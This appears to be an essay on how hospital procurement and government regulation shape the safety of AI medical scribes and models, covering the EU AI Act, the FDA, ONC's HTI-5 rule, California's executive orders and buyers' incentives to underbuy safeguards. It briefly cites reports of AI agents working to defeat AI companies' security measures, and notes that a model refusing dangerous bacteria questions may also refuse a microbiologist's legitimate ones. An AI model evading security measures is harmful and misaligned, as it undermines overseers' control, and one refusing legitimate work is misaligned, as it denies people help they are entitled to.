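A hospital can ask a bidder any question, but if the bidder won't answer, the hospital can only refuse to buy. It has even less influence over the model developer, with which it has no contract. A law can impose duties on the developer directly. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation about what the models can and cannot do. A scribe vendor selling in Europe therefore has a legal claim to some of the facts that American vendors said they could not get.

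The FDA's paper suggests a weaker arrangement, in which model developers could voluntarily send the agency information that it would keep confidential. The FDA would then know more about the model inside a device, but the hospital buying the device would not. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares the arrangement to a manufacturer of gel capsules telling the FDA how it makes them without telling the drug companies that use them.

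Public-records law can also force the release of information that a government buyer already has. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, is running a six-state pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors. The problems included late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and a website for doctors that was not ready. The agency did not announce this, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, obtained the records through a public-records lawsuit, as Nonalgorithmic reports.

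In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. Because they stepped in, the gap doesn't mean that those patients lost their treatment, but a doctor or another buyer would want to know about it. If a private insurer had run the same pilot, no public-records law would have forced it to release the figures.

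### What a breach costs the vendor

A buyer can usually withdraw only its own business, whereas a regulator can fine a vendor or take its product off the market. A vendor that breaks the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a small scribe vendor with a turnover of €40 million would owe at most €1.2 million.

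A hospital that tests the products it buys and is willing to drop a vendor can deter breaches more than a regulator that can impose a larger penalty but seldom checks. Suppose a regulator can fine a vendor $15 million but has only a 1% chance of catching a breach in any year. The expected fine is $150,000. Fernhill runs its own tests on the scribe and has an 80% chance of catching the same breach. If Fernhill then dropped the vendor, the vendor would lose $540,000 a year in profit, so the expected loss is $432,000.

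Buyers can also act on weaker evidence than regulators can. A hospital can decline to renew a contract because its doctors no longer trust the product, but a regulator has to show that the vendor broke a rule. This burden of proof protects vendors from unfair punishment, and it also means cases take a long time or end in a settlement without a fine, as the Texas case against Pieces did.

For a vendor whose customers never test anything, though, the regulator's 1% chance is the only deterrent.

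### How fast the rules change

Purchasing requirements can take effect faster than regulation. The General Services Administration published a draft of its AI clause in June 2026 and made the clause mandatory for new contracts in October. ONC published the HTI-5 proposal on 29 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) and issued the final rule ten months later. The rule takes effect almost exactly a year after the proposal. The AI Act became law in August 2024, and the last of its high-risk duties will start four years later.

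But a new clause normally applies only to new contracts, whereas a law can apply to every vendor on the same day. If hospitals sign three-year contracts that expire evenly over time, a better clause takes effect at a third of them in the first year and at all of them after three years.

Neither purchasing requirements nor regulations can keep up with models that developers retire at two months' notice. This matters less for rules that specify a result, such as a limit on how often a model omits a patient's allergies, than for rules about how a vendor should train its model, which may soon be out of date.

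Rules that an agency can introduce quickly can also be withdrawn quickly. The Pentagon suspended its cybersecurity assessments with an announcement and a memo. ONC had to publish its proposal to withdraw the disclosure rule and consider comments before it could act, and this process gave hospitals a year's warning.

### Who has a say

ONC proposed removing 34 of the 60 criteria in the health IT certification programme, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule removed 14 and revised seven (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026). Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026) describes this as a significant retreat from the overhaul ONC first proposed.

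ONC removed the disclosures about predictive tools, arguing that clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the real readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that sell record software, was pleased that the final rule included a number of its recommendations.

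The FDA has received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They include the American Hospital Association's recommendations, which AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026) describes. Organised groups have the staff to write such documents and most patients don't, but any patient could have objected.

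The hospital and the vendor negotiate Fernhill's contract without inviting comments, and patients have no part in deciding how many omitted allergies are acceptable. A hospital could easily ask its patients' council to review the specification, but the vendor could still negotiate in private to remove what the council asked for.

Some purchasing rules do go through public consultation. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to OMB on Responsible AI Procurement*, the EU held workshops and asked for comments while experts drafted its model clauses, which grew out of clauses Amsterdam developed in 2018. The consultation mattered because many public buyers would use the same wording.

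### Whose harm counts

Suppose Fernhill can pay $40,000 a year for a check that stops its scribe from inventing examination findings. The check would save the hospital $100,000 a year in legal claims and doctors' time, and would prevent another $150,000 in uncompensated harm to patients. Fernhill would buy the check even if it ignored the harm to patients.

Suppose a stranger asks a language model for help building a biological weapon, and Fernhill's scribe runs on the same model. The developer could spend $100 million a year on safeguards that would eliminate a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack costing $1 trillion. The expected benefit is $1 billion a year, ten times the cost. About $90,000 of Fernhill's yearly fees reaches the developer, so if the developer raised its prices 1% to cover the safeguards, Fernhill's share would be $900 a year.

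An attack might cost Fernhill hospital $500,000, so the safeguards would save it an expected $500 a year. Contributing $900 a year towards them would therefore leave it $400 a year worse off. The hospital could easily afford $900, but that sum alone would not buy the safeguards, and if other customers paid for them, it would be protected for free. Its purchasing officer therefore has no reason to raise the subject.

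In general, let *c* be what a safeguard costs the buyer, *b* the harm it saves the buyer, and *e* the harm it saves everyone else. The buyer pays for it if *b* > *c*, but it is worth having if *b* + *e* > *c*. Buyers therefore underbuy safeguards for which

b < c < b + e

The stranger would open his own account with the developer, or with another company that uses the model, rather than use Fernhill's scribe. A clause about how the scribe behaves wouldn't stop him, even if the vendor followed it perfectly. Fernhill would need a clause about how the developer treats its other customers, which no scribe vendor could promise.

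There are already signs of this danger. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to several apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create biological weapons, and to AI agents working to defeat AI companies' security measures.

| Safety behaviour | Who is hurt if it fails | Fernhill's reason to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording stated allergies | Its own patients | Strong, if it expects claims or complaints |
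| Not recording examinations that nobody made | Patients, and insurers that pay for them | Mixed, because a fuller note may justify a higher charge |
| Working equally well for every accent | Some of its patients | Weaker, unless the law requires it |
| Keeping errors out of records sent elsewhere | Patients of other hospitals | Weak |
| Stopping when told to | Its own staff and patients, and possibly outsiders | Strong for its own copy, weak for anyone else's |
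| Refusing to help someone build a weapon | Strangers | Almost none |

Buyers will tend to demand too little of the behaviours in the lower rows of the table, except for the ability to stop their own copy. The middle rows are less clear. For example, an invented examination can harm a patient, but it could also bring the hospital more money if nobody notices. An insurer would have more reason than the hospital to test for this.

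Some safeguards also make a model worse for the buyer. A model that refuses dangerous questions about bacteria may also refuse a hospital microbiologist's legitimate ones. Fernhill might then pay to have the safeguard removed.

A law can protect third parties even when customers don't demand it. California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, whether or not buyers such as hospitals ask them to. As enacted, its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a developer with revenue in the billions, so the law probably depends heavily on publicity and on developers' willingness to follow their own plans. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

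Legislators can also underestimate harm to others. A state has only a weak incentive to protect people abroad, and a company that would have to pay for a safeguard has more reason to lobby than people who might benefit from it. But a legislature is at least supposed to consider everyone in its territory, and Fernhill's purchasing department is not.

Large public buyers lie in between. A state government that buys AI for its offices also pays for hospitals, police and disaster relief, so it bears more of the harm to others (a larger *b* in the formula). That gives it a reason to demand safeguards that a hospital would not.

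### How each depends on the other

Law can make a hospital consider harm it would otherwise ignore. A federal rule requires hospitals to take steps to identify and reduce discrimination in the decision support tools they use, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. The duty falls on the buyer, which usually did not build the tool. A hospital that takes the duty seriously will ask vendors how well their products work for different groups of patients, and a vendor may learn of the law only through these questions.

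With the 31 disclosures, a regulation supplied the purchasing requirement. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide for academic medical centres, made them a required item on its checklist for clinical AI tools. A buyer using the checklist did not have to write the list of disclosures or argue about whether it was reasonable. If a vendor covered by the rule refused to provide them, it was breaking a federal certification requirement.

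ONC's certification programme itself relies on purchasing, since the government shaped record software partly through its requirements for the hospitals that buy it. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) calls the programme voluntary, since companies may sell uncertified software. But hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so few large record vendors could go without a certificate.

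From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them itself. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring them in the purchase agreement and again with every model update. A large health system could probably get them. A small hospital's record vendor may now treat them as optional, and the hospital could hardly threaten to replace its whole record system.

The rule also removes duties to manage the tools' risks. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), the federal government will no longer audit how vendors of certified software monitor a model for declining performance. Hospitals can do that monitoring, but many are poorly equipped for it. In June 2026, the health sector asked the federal health department for help evaluating AI tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*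 (Olsen, 2026).

ONC had a serious argument for withdrawing the disclosures. According to Healthcare Dive, it said there was no public evidence that they had improved care, for instance by leading hospitals to remove untested algorithms or test tools on local data. But the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove it, so there had been little time to produce any. The argument still applies to hospitals that copy the list into their contracts, because a form with 31 facts about a sepsis alert tool will protect patients only if someone reads it and is prepared to reject the tool.

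Buyers can also demand more than the law does, or demand it sooner. Europe's public buyers can use the EU's model clauses to require risk management and human oversight now, more than a year before the AI Act requires them of any high-risk system. Suppliers that have already met these conditions for their customers will find it less costly to comply when the legal duty starts.

Copying legal language into a contract can create terms that a vendor cannot meet. An early version of the EU clauses required training data to be "free of errors and complete", in line with the Act. The Center for Data Innovation objected that this is often impossible or unnecessary. A vendor that signs such a clause is in breach from the first day, and a hospital that knows this will probably never enforce it.

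### California buys where Congress has not legislated

On 30 March 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on how the state buys AI. The order describes public procurement as "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market ..." (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). It gave two state departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts (Governor of California, 2026).

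A company would have to attest to and explain its safeguards against the exploitation or distribution of illegal content, harmful bias in AI models, and violations of civil rights and liberties. *California’s AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* notes that the instruction is not limited to AI vendors. Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* explains that the order binds companies only through what state agencies do next.

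Some of these harms fall on people other than the buyer, such as someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image. A state office buying a document tool has little reason of its own to care whether the vendor's image generator makes such pictures. The order requires the office to ask anyway, so a purchasing rule can cover some harms that ordinary buyers neglect.

According to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26*, the order also called for recommendations on grounds for suspending or disqualifying vendors that a court had found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. A vendor could not lose its contracts merely because an official disliked it, but the state could act only after a court found that the vendor had broken an existing law.

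The rules could have effects outside California because of the state's size. The Government Contractor (2026) expects them to influence companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. That is plausible if vendors find it simpler to have one policy for all customers. But unless California checks what companies attest to, it may have the same trouble the Pentagon had with its contractors' cybersecurity scores.

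The order also lets the state choose vendors independently of the federal government, according to the Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026). California could therefore keep buying from a company that the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk.

In September Newsom went further and ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a "kill switch" that was part of a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). According to the order, California is acting "in the face of inaction by Congress". On 18 November the state released its next steps, which *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes as leading to mandatory safety standards and oversight. Within eight months,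 California went from asking its own suppliers for attestations to planning rules that sound much more like regulation.

### The objection that contracts avoid public lawmaking

Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, argues that agreements between an agency and a vendor are a poor substitute for legislation. A legislature debates a bill in public and votes on it, and the law lasts until another vote changes it. Officials can write a contract term without public debate or a vote, and their successors can delete it.

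Purchasing rules can take effect quickly, which makes them attractive but is also part of the problem. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* points out that opponents of the order could not expect to win a constitutional challenge before the 120-day deadline. It says vendors that want state contracts must follow California's rules, with "no legislation needed". Supporters of the rules may welcome this, but a government can use the same method to impose rules they would hate. It can also use the method for political ends, as the Center for Democracy & Technology warned about the federal AI clause.

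But a government must set some terms for what it buys. If a state hospital bought an AI scribe without safety conditions, it would be accepting the vendor's terms, which no legislature debated either. Legislatures also approve budgets and pass procurement laws that limit what officials may demand. California's order, for example, allows new certifications only where they are consistent with existing procurement statutes. A company that dislikes the terms can usually decline to bid.

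This reply works well for conditions on the product the government will use. A state hospital doesn't need a new statute to require that its AI scribe record allergies. The reply is weaker for conditions on how the vendor treats everyone else, because the government is then using its contract to regulate dealings in which it is not the customer. A company that earns half its revenue from the state also has little real freedom to decline.

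The weaponisation risk falls in the second group. A buyer can protect people outside the contract only by setting conditions on what the developer does for other customers, and those conditions most need a legislature's approval. A legislature could authorise them and require agencies to publish drafts and answer comments, as the General Services Administration did with its clause. It could instead apply the rule directly to every developer, including those that never sell to the state.
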